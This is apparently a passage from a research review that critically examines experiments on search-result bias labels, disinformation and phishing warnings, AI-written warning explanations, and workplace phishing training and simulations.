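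Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, repeated the label test with 257 people and more realistic lists. They generated 40 rankings for each level of bias instead of using two fixed templates. Average diversity was 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without (p = .026). This difference was not significant at their threshold of .0063, which they had set because they were running eight tests.

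The effect of labels became significant when Cau and Tintarev removed the 49 people who had not opened any result. Montgomery and colleagues warn against this practice, and it may well matter here, because about two thirds of the 49 had seen the more one-sided lists, which Cau and Tintarev themselves suspect put people off. Wu and colleagues had excluded such people from the start, so both experiments found a significant effect of labels only in an analysis that leaves out people who clicked nothing. Labels probably make clicks somewhat more varied, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Cau and Tintarev also asked for opinions before and after the search, but they don't report whether labels changed them.

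Both experiments used only results that the model Wu and colleagues trained had classified correctly, so we don't know how many people would have noticed a wrong label. A search engine using the model would show a fair number of wrong labels, because the model scored 0.72 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

### Disinformation warnings

Browsers warn people about dangerous websites in two main ways. A contextual warning appears beside a link or in a corner of the screen, and people can ignore it. An interstitial warning fills the screen after a click, and people have to respond before the page opens. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020) adapted both kinds from Google's security warnings and tested whether they would also steer people away from disinformation.

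The researchers began with 40 students, who used Google to look up simple facts, such as the party of Taiwan's premier. They named two websites for each fact and asked the students to start with the first, but let them switch for any reason. In two of the four tasks, the first website carried a warning. Half the students saw contextual warnings and half saw interstitial ones, which gave 40 encounters with each kind.

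Students clicked through the contextual warning in 33 of 40 encounters and the interstitial warning in 18 of 40. They visited the second website in 11 encounters with the contextual warning and 23 with the interstitial. In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 20 students in the contextual group said they had not been aware of any disinformation warning. Four had seen nothing, and others had noticed the icon but not the text. All 20 students in the interstitial group noticed the warning, but only 12 understood that it was about disinformation. Seven thought it was about a virus or some other harm and quickly went back without reading it.

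The students' comments suggested that the interstitial warning might have worked by informing people, frightening them, or making the page more trouble than it was worth. Kaiser and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a second experiment with 238 online workers and eight interstitial designs. Four designs explained the problem in black text on white. The other four were meant to frighten, with white text on red and little explanation. The starkest showed a skull with only a statement that the website was dangerous.

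People clicked through 16 percent of the warnings. They went to another source in 86 percent of the rounds with a warning, compared with 19 percent of the rounds without one. The design of the warning made little difference. Liberal participants went to another source 87 percent of the time with the design that people understood best, and 85 percent of the time with the one they understood worst. The rates for the most and least frightening designs were also similar (85 and 82 percent). The differences were somewhat larger among conservatives, but the groups were very small and none of the differences was significant.

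Kaiser and colleagues therefore suspect that friction explains most of the effect, but they note that they didn't test this. There are two reasons for caution. First, the design that liberals understood worst was also the one that frightened them most. If information and fear both work, a clear but calm warning and a vague but scary one could turn away equal numbers of people, a possibility Kaiser and colleagues mention in a footnote. Second, the comparisons were imprecise. By a rough calculation, the 2-point difference between the best and worst understood designs has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

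All eight designs had the same layout and the same two buttons, so friction never varied. As in the experiments that hid agreeing search results, no version required the extra click without also showing the warning.

These results are hard to treat as a success against disinformation, because Kaiser and colleagues did not choose the flagged pages for being false. In the second experiment, the warning appeared on the first relevant news article a person opened, and that article contained the correct answer. The 86 percent figure therefore measures how readily people obey a warning when other sources are one click away, not whether warnings help them tell good articles from bad ones. If anything, it suggests that an interstitial warning on an accurate article would drive away most of its readers.

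People had little reason to resist, since they were looking up obscure facts and had no stake in the answer. One student who did understand the warning said it made them want to see the page, because they disliked being told what they could read. That reaction might be more common with political news that people care about. Several students distrusted warnings because of past false alarms, and one expected to turn the feature off if warnings appeared often.

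Kaiser and colleagues review studies that measured beliefs, which their own study did not. Most used "disputed" or "rated false" labels on social media posts, and the results were mixed. In one, labels made stories seem less accurate, but the effect was gone when people saw the same stories again later. In another, labelling some false headlines made people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones, presumably because they assumed someone had checked those too. The researchers called this the implied truth effect. It is a particular concern for a search engine, which could check only a small share of the pages it lists.

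Facebook began to label disputed stories in December 2016, and Google and Bing later added fact-check notices. Facebook dropped its "disputed" label after internal studies found that it did little. These notices were mostly contextual, the kind that the students overlooked. An experiment by Ludolph and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues describe, came closer to a real search engine's display. It placed warnings in the information box on a page of Google results about vaccination, where half the results came from anti-vaccination websites. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect on what people knew or thought about vaccines, but a warning combined with clear facts did have an effect. This suggests that information affects beliefs even if it hardly affects whether people turn back from a page.

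### Humility exercises and a search coach

Bredius (2023), in *Boosting Intellectual Humility to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search*, tested a boost in the form of a short exercise in intellectual humility, which means accepting that one's beliefs may be wrong and being open to learning from people who disagree. One version of the exercise was a short text about the benefits of humility, another was a questionnaire that got people to think about their own humility, and a third combined the two.

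In a first experiment, all three versions of the exercise raised people's ratings of their own humility. These ratings are weak evidence that the exercises changed anyone's attitude, because someone who has just read that humility is a good thing may give themselves a higher score. In a second experiment, people did one of the exercises and then searched for information on a debated topic. Bredius found no significant difference in how they searched. Rieger, who supervised the work, also reports no effect on the share of clicks on results that agreed with people's views or on how thoroughly they searched.

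Rieger suggests that a familiar-looking results page brings back old habits, whatever people have just read. When asked how they had searched, 57 of 299 people said they had followed the ranking. Another 100 gave reasons related to humility, such as wanting to see different views. This second group went further down the list (to the ninth or tenth result on average, compared with the fifth) and spent longer on the task. But about the same share of their clicks went to results that agreed with their views, 30 percent compared with 33 percent for the first group.

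The page itself may explain this, because its results alternated between viewpoints. People who just followed the ranking got a balanced selection, which left little confirmation bias for an exercise to reduce. A more one-sided page would be a better test. Rieger also noticed that people opened a smaller share of agreeing results when the first result was neutral. This comparison was not planned and needs repeating, but a search engine could easily put a neutral result first.

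A newer kind of boost gives advice during the search. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chatbot that coaches people in judging sources but does not answer their question. It might suggest checking what other websites say about a source. Each of the 261 participants answered one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps with low back pain. One group had an ordinary list of results. A second group also had an overview written by an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. The third had the list, the overview and the chatbot.

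| | Ordinary list | List and wrong overview | List, wrong overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 66% | 43% | 52% |
| Opened at least one result | 85% | 64% | 42% |

The wrong overview did clear harm. Bink and colleagues suggest that the coach may have offset some of it, because the group with the coach did not differ significantly from the group with the ordinary list. But the coach group still scored 14 points lower, and that difference (p = .043) was non-significant only under the stricter threshold they had set because they ran four tests. Comparing the two groups that saw the wrong overview isolates the coach's effect. The group with the coach scored 9 points higher, but with 173 people that difference could easily be chance.

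The coach may also have used up time and patience that people would otherwise have spent reading. Nearly everyone with access to it used it, usually before searching, and the average conversation lasted about three minutes. Some said it made them think, while others complained that it kept asking questions when they wanted an answer. Across all three groups, 62 percent of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that reading helped, since more careful people may both read more and answer better. But it does make the drop in reading worrying, especially since the coach was supposed to encourage reading.

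People also strongly preferred positive answers. Search extracts saying that a treatment works were about twice as common as extracts saying that it doesn't, but they got 56 percent of first clicks, compared with 2 percent for the negative ones. Most people correctly concluded that melatonin helps with jet lag, but most were wrong about the two treatments that don't work. The coach had no access to people's queries, clicks or search results, so it couldn't point out that they were opening only pages saying that the treatment worked.

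## Which phishing warnings stop people from clicking?

Whether a link in an email is genuine has a definite answer, unlike the question of what mix of opinions a person should read. Researchers who test phishing warnings can therefore count two kinds of mistake, opening a phishing link and avoiding a genuine one, though most have concentrated on the first.

### How a link hides its destination

A link's visible text doesn't have to match the address it opens, so a button that reads "Start shopping" can lead anywhere. Most email programs show the address only in small type when the mouse rests on the link, and on a phone people usually have to press and hold the link to see it. Anyone who looks still has to find the domain, the part of the address that identifies who controls the website. In paypal.com-login.com, the domain is com-login.com, and whoever registered it can put "paypal" in front.

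Some people fall for fake addresses because they don't know how to read them, but *URL Inspection Tasks* (Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which inattention mattered more than lack of education. Someone who could spot a fake address may still click without looking at it. The wording of the email is also becoming less reliable as a clue. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI-written phishing emails aimed at particular individuals as realistic and not very suspicious. Many newer warnings therefore try to get people to look at the address.

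### Moving the warning to the link

Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019), in *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, recruited 701 paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to go through ten emails and report whether the links worked. The researchers did not mention phishing, but three of the emails, apparently from Chase, Venmo and Yahoo, contained a link to a fake domain.

There were seven groups of about 100 people each. One saw no warning, and another saw a banner across the top of each phishing email. Four groups saw a warning beside the phishing link itself, headed "Fake Website, Don't Click!", with the link's real domain underneath. This warning was either visible from the start (static) or appeared when the mouse reached the link (on hover). For two of these four groups, the link in the email was also disabled, so people who wanted to continue had to click the real address inside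 the warning (focused attention). The last group saw a full-screen browser warning after clicking.

| Warning | Click-through rate on phishing links |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Banner above the email | 44% |
| At the link, static | 34% |
| At the link, on hover | 30% |
| At the link, static, with focused attention | 16% |
| Full-screen browser warning | 12% |
| At the link, on hover, with focused attention | 9% |

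People who saw the banner moved the mouse over more links and stayed longer on the phishing ones. Petelka and colleagues think they were searching for the dangerous link, but many clicked it anyway. Averaged over the static and hover versions, the click rate fell to about 32 percent when the warning was at the link and to about 12 percent with focused attention. Whether the warning was static or appeared on hover made no detectable difference, so the best design's 9 percent probably overstates the benefit of focused attention slightly, and 12 percent is a safer estimate.

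The browser warning's 12 percent is not strictly comparable with the other figures, which are for clicks in the email. People saw the browser warning only after clicking the link, so its figure must be for those who continued past it. The task matters too, because a person who has to report whether a link works has the answer as soon as a warning fills the screen, and has no reason to continue.

Petelka and colleagues make this point only about the browser warning, but it applies to the others to some extent. People can also get the answer from a label reading "Fake Website" beside a link, without clicking. More people will use a warning this way when it is harder to miss, so the task may have exaggerated the differences between designs.

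The warnings didn't put people off links in general. Participants clicked about 48 percent of the genuine links, with no detectable difference between groups. But none of those links carried a warning, so the experiment can't show whether people were judging the flagged links or just obeying the label.

Click rates also don't show what people think a warning is about. In Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn (2025), *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, 18 people thought aloud as they encountered different warning designs. Depending on when the warning appeared, some worried less about the link and became suspicious of the app showing the warning, which they feared was invading their privacy.

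### Disabling the link or making people wait

Another way to hold people's attention is a time delay, which makes a suspicious link unclickable for a few seconds. *TORPEDO* (Volkamer, Renaud and Reinheimer, 2016) describes an early version, an add-on for the Thunderbird email program. People using it judged 85 percent of phishing emails correctly, compared with 43 percent for people who saw the link's address only in its usual place, in small type at the edge of the window. But the add-on also moved the address next to the link and highlighted the domain, so the delay may have contributed little.

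Petelka, Berens and colleagues (2025), in *Restricting the Link*, tested the delay separately. They gave 1,320 people an inbox of 15 emails, three of them phishing, and again asked whether the links worked. One group saw no warning, and the other ten saw a warning on hover, headed "This link might be dangerous!", with or without focused attention and with a delay of zero, two, three, four or five seconds.

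People clicked 87.5 percent of the phishing links without a warning and 43.9 percent with one. Among the warnings, those with a delay had an average click rate of 42.2 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for those without. The length of the delay made no detectable difference in the main test, where two seconds did about as well as five, though there was a hint of a slight advantage for five in a follow-up analysis. Warnings that used focused attention had an average click rate of 38.5 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for those that didn't.

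These averages overlap, because half the people with a delay also had focused attention. Separating them gives about 58 percent for the plain warning, 47 percent for a delay alone, 42 percent for focused attention alone and 37.5 percent for both. Petelka and colleagues report 42.1 percent for the plain warning, which can't be right if their other averages are. That figure matches the one calculated here for focused attention alone.

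The two measures therefore worked best together, as Petelka and colleagues conclude, but adding a delay to focused attention lowered the click rate by only about five percentage points, and the difference wasn't significant for any length of delay. In their regression, each measure had less effect when the other was present. A designer who has already disabled the link probably gains little by making people wait as well. The evidence that focused attention beats a delay is weaker than the paper suggests, since the group with focused attention alone didn't differ significantly from any of the four groups with a delay alone.

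Each participant also saw the warning on one genuine link, as if the email program had made a mistake. People clicked this link 33 percent of the time with focused attention and 41 percent with a delay, rates no higher than those for phishing links. People in the same groups clicked 74 to 81 percent of the prominent genuine links that had no warning. So the warning strongly reduced clicking, but people showed no sign of noticing when it was wrong. However, the mistaken warning came near the end of the inbox, after the three correct ones, and people clicked less with each warning they saw.

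The results for different types of phishing address support the same conclusion. Some addresses were gibberish (hrzzhfs.xyz), some used a relevant keyword (client-mail-services.com) and some included the company's name (google-services.com). Focused attention reduced clicks by 9 points for gibberish, 10 or 11 for keywords and 11 for company names. If it worked by getting people to read the address, it should have helped most with gibberish. People who did read the address also couldn't always tell whether it was genuine. One participant found westernunion-pay.com suspicious, but added that "for all I know, that's their actual website".

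Focused attention and delays thus seem to discourage people from clicking any link they are applied to, rather than helping them judge which links are safe. Their value therefore depends on how often the email program flags the right link. Petelka and colleagues' 2019 paper cites a detection system that wrongly flagged 1.35 percent of genuine items at best, and an estimate that one email in 2,000 is phishing. At those rates, a program that warned about everything it flagged would put warnings on about 27 genuine emails for every phishing email. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it would still put warnings on about two.

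### Asking people where the link leads

Lain and colleagues tried to improve judgement directly. When someone clicks a link, their program shows the address and has the person identify the domain by choosing it from a list, highlighting it with the mouse, or retyping it, depending on the version.

Suppose an email that appears to come from PayPal links to paypal.com-login.com. A person who believes the email and has to retype the domain will probably type "paypal.com". The program compares this with the real domain, com-login.com, shows the mismatch and asks whether to continue. A person who has to highlight the domain instead will highlight "paypal.com" within the longer address, which leads to the same warning. In the list version, the list includes both domains and the person picks the wrong one. Naming the impersonated company this way accounted for 45 to 50 percent of the mistakes people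 made when highlighting or retyping phishing domains.

The main experiment had 1,573 American participants, out of 2,673 across all versions of the study. Each played an employee of a fictional company and had 15 minutes to deal with 14 emails, three of them phishing. They had to open the links in genuine emails and report anything suspicious. One group had an ordinary inbox. After each click, a second group saw a page that repeated the link's address and asked them to confirm. A third group had to drag the pieces of the address into place before confirming. The largest group got the inspection tasks.

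| What happened after a click | Phishing links opened | Genuine links opened | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary inbox) | 74.5% | 90.6% | 16 points |
| Page asking for confirmation | 57.2% | 87.9% | 31 points |
| Dragging the address into place | 61.0% | 89.4% | 28 points |
| Inspection task | 35.0% | 82.1% | 47 points |

The pages appeared on both genuine and phishing links, so the last column is a simple measure of how well people told the two apart. It almost tripled with the inspection tasks.

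The dragging task shows that effort explains little of this. People spent six or seven seconds on it, about as long as on highlighting, and had to handle every part of the address. But nobody could get it wrong, so it never revealed a mistaken belief about where the link led. It prevented no more clicks than the confirmation page, which took about three seconds. Seeing the address again in larger type seems to have prevented some clicks.

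The inspection tasks added a question that people could answer wrongly. Part of the benefit came before they answered. Depending on the task, people reported 29 to 43 percent of the phishing emails while the task was still on the screen. When they answered wrongly and saw the mismatch, they reported another 33 to 46 percent of those emails. The tasks also came with a tutorial and a button explaining what a domain is, which may account for some of the gain.

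Retyping worked best against look-alike spellings such as paypai.com, where it reduced successful phishing from 79 to 17 percent. People tend to read the misspelt name as the real one and type the real one, which exposes the difference. Highlighting only reduced the figure to 47 percent, because a person can highlight "paypai.com" without noticing the misspelling. Retyping was less effective against addresses like paypal-login.com, where people still opened 43 percent of the links. Someone who copies that domain accurately reaches the fake site unless they know that PayPal doesn't use it.

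The tasks also led people to report more genuine emails as suspicious, 17 percent of those with links compared with 9 percent in the ordinary inbox. Lain and colleagues describe the drop in correctly handled genuine emails as not statistically significant, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. Even under the least favourable assumption, that each participant treated all seven of their genuine links identically, a gap of 8.5 percentage points in a sample this size would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

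Many answers were also wrong for genuine links (30 percent with highlighting and 19 percent with retyping), mostly because people selected or typed too much of the address. Nearly 90 percent of the people who answered wrongly continued anyway. Continuing was the right choice, but it also gave them practice in dismissing the message that is supposed to catch phishing. Retyping took a median of ten seconds, and people found it the most annoying of the three tasks. Lain and colleagues recommend using the tasks only occasionally, in places that need high security.

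In a longer session with 25 emails and another 500 Americans, the tasks reduced successful phishing from 83 to 49 percent, about the same reduction as before. Among German participants, it fell from 53 to 26 percent. In Japan, the tasks reduced it from 82 to 57 percent, but the simple confirmation page reduced it almost as much, to 61 percent. The Japanese participants were older, and the addresses weren't in Japanese script. Lain and colleagues also suspect that some people misunderstood the task and, after correctly picking out the phishing domain, continued because they thought that was all they had to do.

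### Explanations written by language models

A warning can also explain what is wrong with a particular email. Writing such explanations by hand is slow, so Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, tested whether language models could do it. They compared explanations written by experts with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, both now well behind the current models. Some of the models' explanations pointed to a suspicious feature, such as an address made up of numbers. Others were counterfactual, describing what would have made the email safe.

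The experiment had 750 participants in five groups of 150. They tried out an email program on behalf of a fictional user whose inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. A warning appeared if they clicked a phishing link, and the experiment measured how often they continued past it. When the warnings explained suspicious features, people continued past 7.5 percent of Claude's and 14.6 percent of Llama's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .084). People found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts'.

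Claude's explanations didn't differ significantly from the experts' either, but the data are too thin to support Cau and colleagues' conclusion that replacing experts with Claude doesn't reduce protection. With two phishing emails per person and few people continuing, Claude could be several points better or worse than the experts. To show that it is no worse, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and then rule out anything larger. The expert group's data also came from an earlier experiment, so its members weren't randomly assigned alongside the others.

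No group saw a warning without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that explanations help. For that evidence, Cau and colleagues rely on the earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues, in which explanations reduced the rate from 20.8 to 11.8 percent. Cau and colleagues also chose the two models from 13 candidates and checked every explanation for invented details before using it. An email program that writes a new explanation for each message would not have this check.

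One genuine email carried a warning by mistake. When the warning explained suspicious features, 14 percent of people continued past it, compared with 10 percent when it gave a counterfactual explanation. This difference could easily be chance. Cau and colleagues present the lower figure as an advantage of counterfactuals, but the link was safe, so a higher figure is better by their own definition. With both types of explanation, at least 86 percent of people turned back from the genuine link, about as many as turned back from phishing. However, in an earlier experiment with 300 people, *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain*, Buono, Desolda and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped stop people from discarding genuine emails that carried a mistaken warning.

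Explanations might also work partly as a boost, by teaching people something they can use later. In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) built a browser warning that shows a screenshot of the blocked website with up to four suspicious features marked and explained. A small language model on the user's computer fills in the explanations from a list of 26 common features, which limits what it can fabricate. The system produced warnings for 94 percent of 7,091 live phishing websites, and 96 percent of those warnings were correct.

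Saha Roy and colleagues then showed 150 people either these explanatory warnings or Google's standard ones and had them judge other websites without warnings. Those who had seen the explanations were significantly more accurate, and people who knew little about security improved most. This is better evidence of learning than a lower click rate, though the test took place in the same session as the warnings.

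### The limits of a pretend inbox

All of these email experiments used invented inboxes, where a careless click does no harm. In the 2025 experiment by Petelka and colleagues, 59 percent of participants said they had clicked links because they felt safe doing so in a study, and 71 percent thought the warnings were a central part of the study. For safety, the phishing links led to the real companies' websites, and 131 people mentioned that this made them trust the warnings less or click through later ones. Feeling safe and losing trust in the warnings probably raised the click rates, while the task of checking links may have lowered them for the most noticeable warnings.

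Petelka and colleagues accept that the exact click rates won't carry over to real email, but they expect the differences between warning designs to. That seems reasonable for large differences within one experiment. Comparing rates between experiments is much riskier. A warning shown on hover, without focused attention or a delay, had a click rate of 30 percent in 2019 and about 58 percent in 2025. The later warning had milder wording, and the emails, participants and instructions also differed.

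People also can't use some of their normal knowledge when they judge emails in an invented inbox. They usually know whether they have ordered a parcel or share documents with a certain colleague, but they can't know this about a fictional employee. Lain and colleagues partly made up for this by telling participants which web addresses their company used. People need some idea of the right domain to notice a wrong one, so this probably made the inspection tasks look more effective than they would be with an unfamiliar supplier.

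Phishing was also far more common than in real life, at two or three emails in every 10 to 15, so participants had good reason to stay alert after the first warning. The 2025 experiment on focused attention and delays excluded phones, where users can't hover over a link with a mouse. No participant used any of these designs for more than one session, so the experiments can't show how people respond once the warnings become routine.

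## Do phishing warnings still work in real workplaces and over time?

Some employers have let researchers test phishing warnings and training on their staff during normal work. The employer sends everyone harmless imitations of phishing emails among their ordinary mail, and randomly chosen staff get a warning or a training page with them. Staff usually know that such tests happen, but not when. These trials give much better evidence than the online experiments of how busy people behave, and the two kinds of study don't always agree.

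### Eleven measures in one hospital

In May 2024, a large German university hospital sent 7,044 staff an email offering a cafeteria voucher, with a link to a copy of the hospital's login page. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) describes how the hospital randomly split the staff into twelve groups of 587. One group got the email unchanged, and each of the others got it with a different protective measure that is easy to add to an ordinary email system.

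| Measure | Tried to log in | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | – |
| Coloured warning banner, with the sender marked as untrustworthy | 1% | 94% |
| Delivery to the spam folder | 2% | 90% |
| Coloured warning banner | 3% | 83% |
| Plain-text warning banner | 3% | 80% |
| Link disabled, so that people had to copy the address | 6% | 61% |
| "External" tag in three places | 7% | 58% |
| "External" tag as a banner | 8% | 53% |
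| Warning page after the click | 9% | 44% |
| "External" tag in the sender field | 13% | 24% (not significant) |
| Sender's display name removed | 14% | 18% (not significant) |
| "External" tag in the subject line | 14% | 17% (not significant) |

In the hospital, even the plain banner prevented 80 percent of login attempts, while the warning page prevented 44 percent. The 2019 online experiment by Petelka and colleagues found the opposite order: a banner above the email cut clicks by less than half, and a full-screen warning after the click did far better. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. The online participants had to find out whether each link worked, so they couldn't just skip a suspicious email. A nurse who sees a warning above an email offering a cafeteria voucher can move on to the next message, whereas someone who has already clicked has shown that they want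 the voucher. The warning pages also differed in design.

The low stakes may also have made the disabled link look more effective than it is. Tolsdorf and colleagues suspect that people would make the effort to copy the address if the email were about their pay.

All the figures for warning banners apply only when the email system has recognised the phishing email. The hospital put banners only on emails it knew to be fake, and each person saw their banner only once. Tolsdorf and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how well banners work. Even with the best banner, if 1 percent of recipients try to log in and they decide independently, an attacker who sends 300 emails has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one person.

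### Clicks, logins and staff groups

Most phishing trials count clicks, but Tolsdorf and colleagues counted login attempts, because handing over a password does harm, while opening a fraudulent page on a well-maintained computer rarely does. In a simulation at the hospital in January, without any protective measures, 85 percent of the people who clicked then tried to log in, and this share varied little between emails. With the measures in place in May, the share averaged 68 percent and was as low as 46 percent for one measure. Some people evidently changed their minds after clicking. Counting only clicks would miss this, along with any benefit from a warning page that appears after the click. Login attempts still overstate the harm a little, because the hospital didn't record what people typed and so counted anyone who entered nonsense.

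Tolsdorf and colleagues also conclude that the measures worked much better for some staff than for others. The warning page cut login attempts by 69 percent among "other personnel", a mixed group that included cleaners, kitchen staff and technicians, but by only 12 percent among medical staff. Disabling the link cut attempts by 62 to 77 percent in three of the four staff groups, but by only 8 percent in administration and IT. Warning banners cut them by at least 75 percent in all four groups.

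Apart from the banners, these comparisons rest on very few people. Each measure reached 100 medical staff. Without any measure, 17 tried to log in, and with the warning page about 15 did. In administration and IT, the disabled link reduced the number from 12 to 11. With eleven measures and four staff groups, chance alone will produce some striking contrasts. The group labels are also imprecise, because only 746 of the targeted staff belonged to administration and IT, and the researchers moved about 450 people from other jobs into that group to reach the size they needed.

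The ranking of the groups also changed from one email to the next. Nursing and functional staff had the highest login rate in January, at 29 percent, but in May their rate without protection was 13 percent, about half that of other personnel. An email about a cafeteria voucher appeals to different people than one about a payroll system.

### Fifteen months in one company

Testing whether a warning keeps working takes more than one email. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large logistics, finance, transport and IT company from July 2019 to October 2020. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. A third of the employees saw no warnings. Another third saw a short warning above each of these emails, stating that it looked suspicious. The rest saw a detailed warning that also listed reasons, such as a mismatch between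 the sender's name and address.

Employees clicked on 10.1 percent of the emails without a warning, 3.6 percent of those with a short one and 3.3 percent of those with a detailed one. Dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, fell from 7.6 percent to 2.5 percent with the short warning and 2.3 percent with the detailed one. Both warnings thus cut clicks and dangerous actions by about two thirds. The small advantage of the detailed warning was not statistically significant. Giving reasons may help a little, but much less than having a warning at all.

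It is debatable how far this counts as a lasting effect. The trial ran for 15 months, but people saw a warning only about once every two months, which is hardly often enough for anyone to tire of the warnings. Lain and colleagues also report totals for the whole period, which could hide a gradual decline. The company put the warnings only on its own test emails, not on real messages that its filter classed as suspicious but let through. Every warning was therefore correct, and some employees may have worked out that a warning meant a test.

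### Warnings compared with training

Many employers rely on embedded training, in which anyone who falls for a simulated phishing email lands on a page that explains what they missed. The 15-month trial also tested this by showing the page to half of the employees who fell for an email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions over the whole trial, against 2,155 for the other half.

People were randomly assigned to receive the training page, which they didn't have to read, and the difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a later survey, 43 percent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so this explanation is plausible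 but not well supported.

A larger trial found that training had a small benefit. Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds. One group got no training. Four others saw a training page each time they failed. The page was static or interactive, and its advice was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports that the trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of people clicked on a message about an Outlook password, compared with 31 percent for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56 percent of employees had clicked at least once.

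The 1.7 points are an average over everyone in the trained groups, including the many people who had never seen a training page because they had never failed a test. The effect on those who had seen one may have been several points. But an employer that uses embedded training will get the average effect, because the training reaches only people who fail a test.

Most of those people didn't read the page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. People who completed an interactive session had 19 percent lower odds of failing later than people who were offered one and didn't finish it, but this may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who finished the static training did no better than those who didn't. However, finishing the static training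 required only clicking a button at the end, while finishing the interactive training required answering every question. Finishing the interactive training is therefore a stronger sign that someone is careful, so self-selection could still explain the difference.

Yearly security courses did no better. Employees who had taken the course in the past month failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

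Warnings thus have a much better record than training, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the trials showed warnings on every phishing email assigned to have one. In practice, warnings appear only on emails that a detector flags, while a trained employee could in principle spot the rest. Warnings cut clicks by about 65 percent in the company trial, and training reduced the odds of failure by about 10 percent in San Diego. If these figures held elsewhere, warnings would roughly match training if the detector flagged one in seven of the phishing emails that reached inboxes. That is a low threshold, though the emails that a detector misses may also be the most convincing ones.

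More favourable results for training come from a study without a control group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) tracked more than 1,300 employees of 20 related companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before returning to work. The failure rate dropped from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter. However, the emails changed from month to month and their success rates ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so the later ones may just have been easier to spot.

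Tóth and colleagues also credit the feedback for the fact that about 70 percent of those who fell for one email never fell for another. But most people wouldn't have repeated the mistake anyway. On average, people fell for 5.1 percent of the emails and received about ten each. If everyone had that same chance of falling for each email and learned nothing, 78 percent of those who fell for any would have fallen for exactly one.

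Repeat clicking doesn't by itself show that training made people worse. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing simulations at an American university. People who clicked in one simulation clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so they can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. Still, the estimate gives no sign that the pages protected people overall.

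Simulations also upset some staff. At the German hospital, 530 of the staff who fell for the January emails answered a short survey, and 60 percent of them said they had felt at least moderately scared.

### Is training just a reminder?

Training helps even though so few people read it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of those who failed saw the usual training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no notice that they had failed.

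In the control group, 10 of the 127 people who fell for at least one email fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 with the training page and 2 of 136 with the warning email. The two treatments didn't differ significantly on this measure, but people who got the warning email clicked on fewer links than those who got the training. In interviews, most people who had failed repeatedly said they hadn't gone through the training material. Some who had read it already knew the advice. They blamed haste and the large number of emails.

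The conclusion that training works as a reminder fits the interviews well, but it is based on small numbers. The training page's benefit comes almost entirely from the few people who failed three times, because the share who failed exactly twice was about the same as in the control group (21 and 24 percent). The alternative, an email copied to the boss, was a threat as well as a reminder. A plain message that the person had failed a test, with no lesson or consequences, would have been a better comparison.

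A reminder effect would help explain why training failed in the 15-month trial, as Lain and colleagues suggest, because the emails were further apart and people had time to forget. Employers would then have to send reminders often, but people may stop noticing reminders they see all the time.

### Getting used to warnings

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, measured this habituation over a five-day working week. Each day, participants looked at security warnings in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which estimates brain activity from changes in blood flow, while the researchers tracked their eyes. As a warning was repeated within a session, activity in brain areas that process images fell, and participants' eyes rested on the warning less often. According to a summary quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we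 don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline across the week.

The researchers also tried polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance each time. These held people's attention significantly better, even with only four versions. *From Warning to Wallpaper* reports a similar advantage in two smaller experiments. One tested 25 people in a scanner, and the other used mouse movements to measure the attention of 80 people on their own computers.

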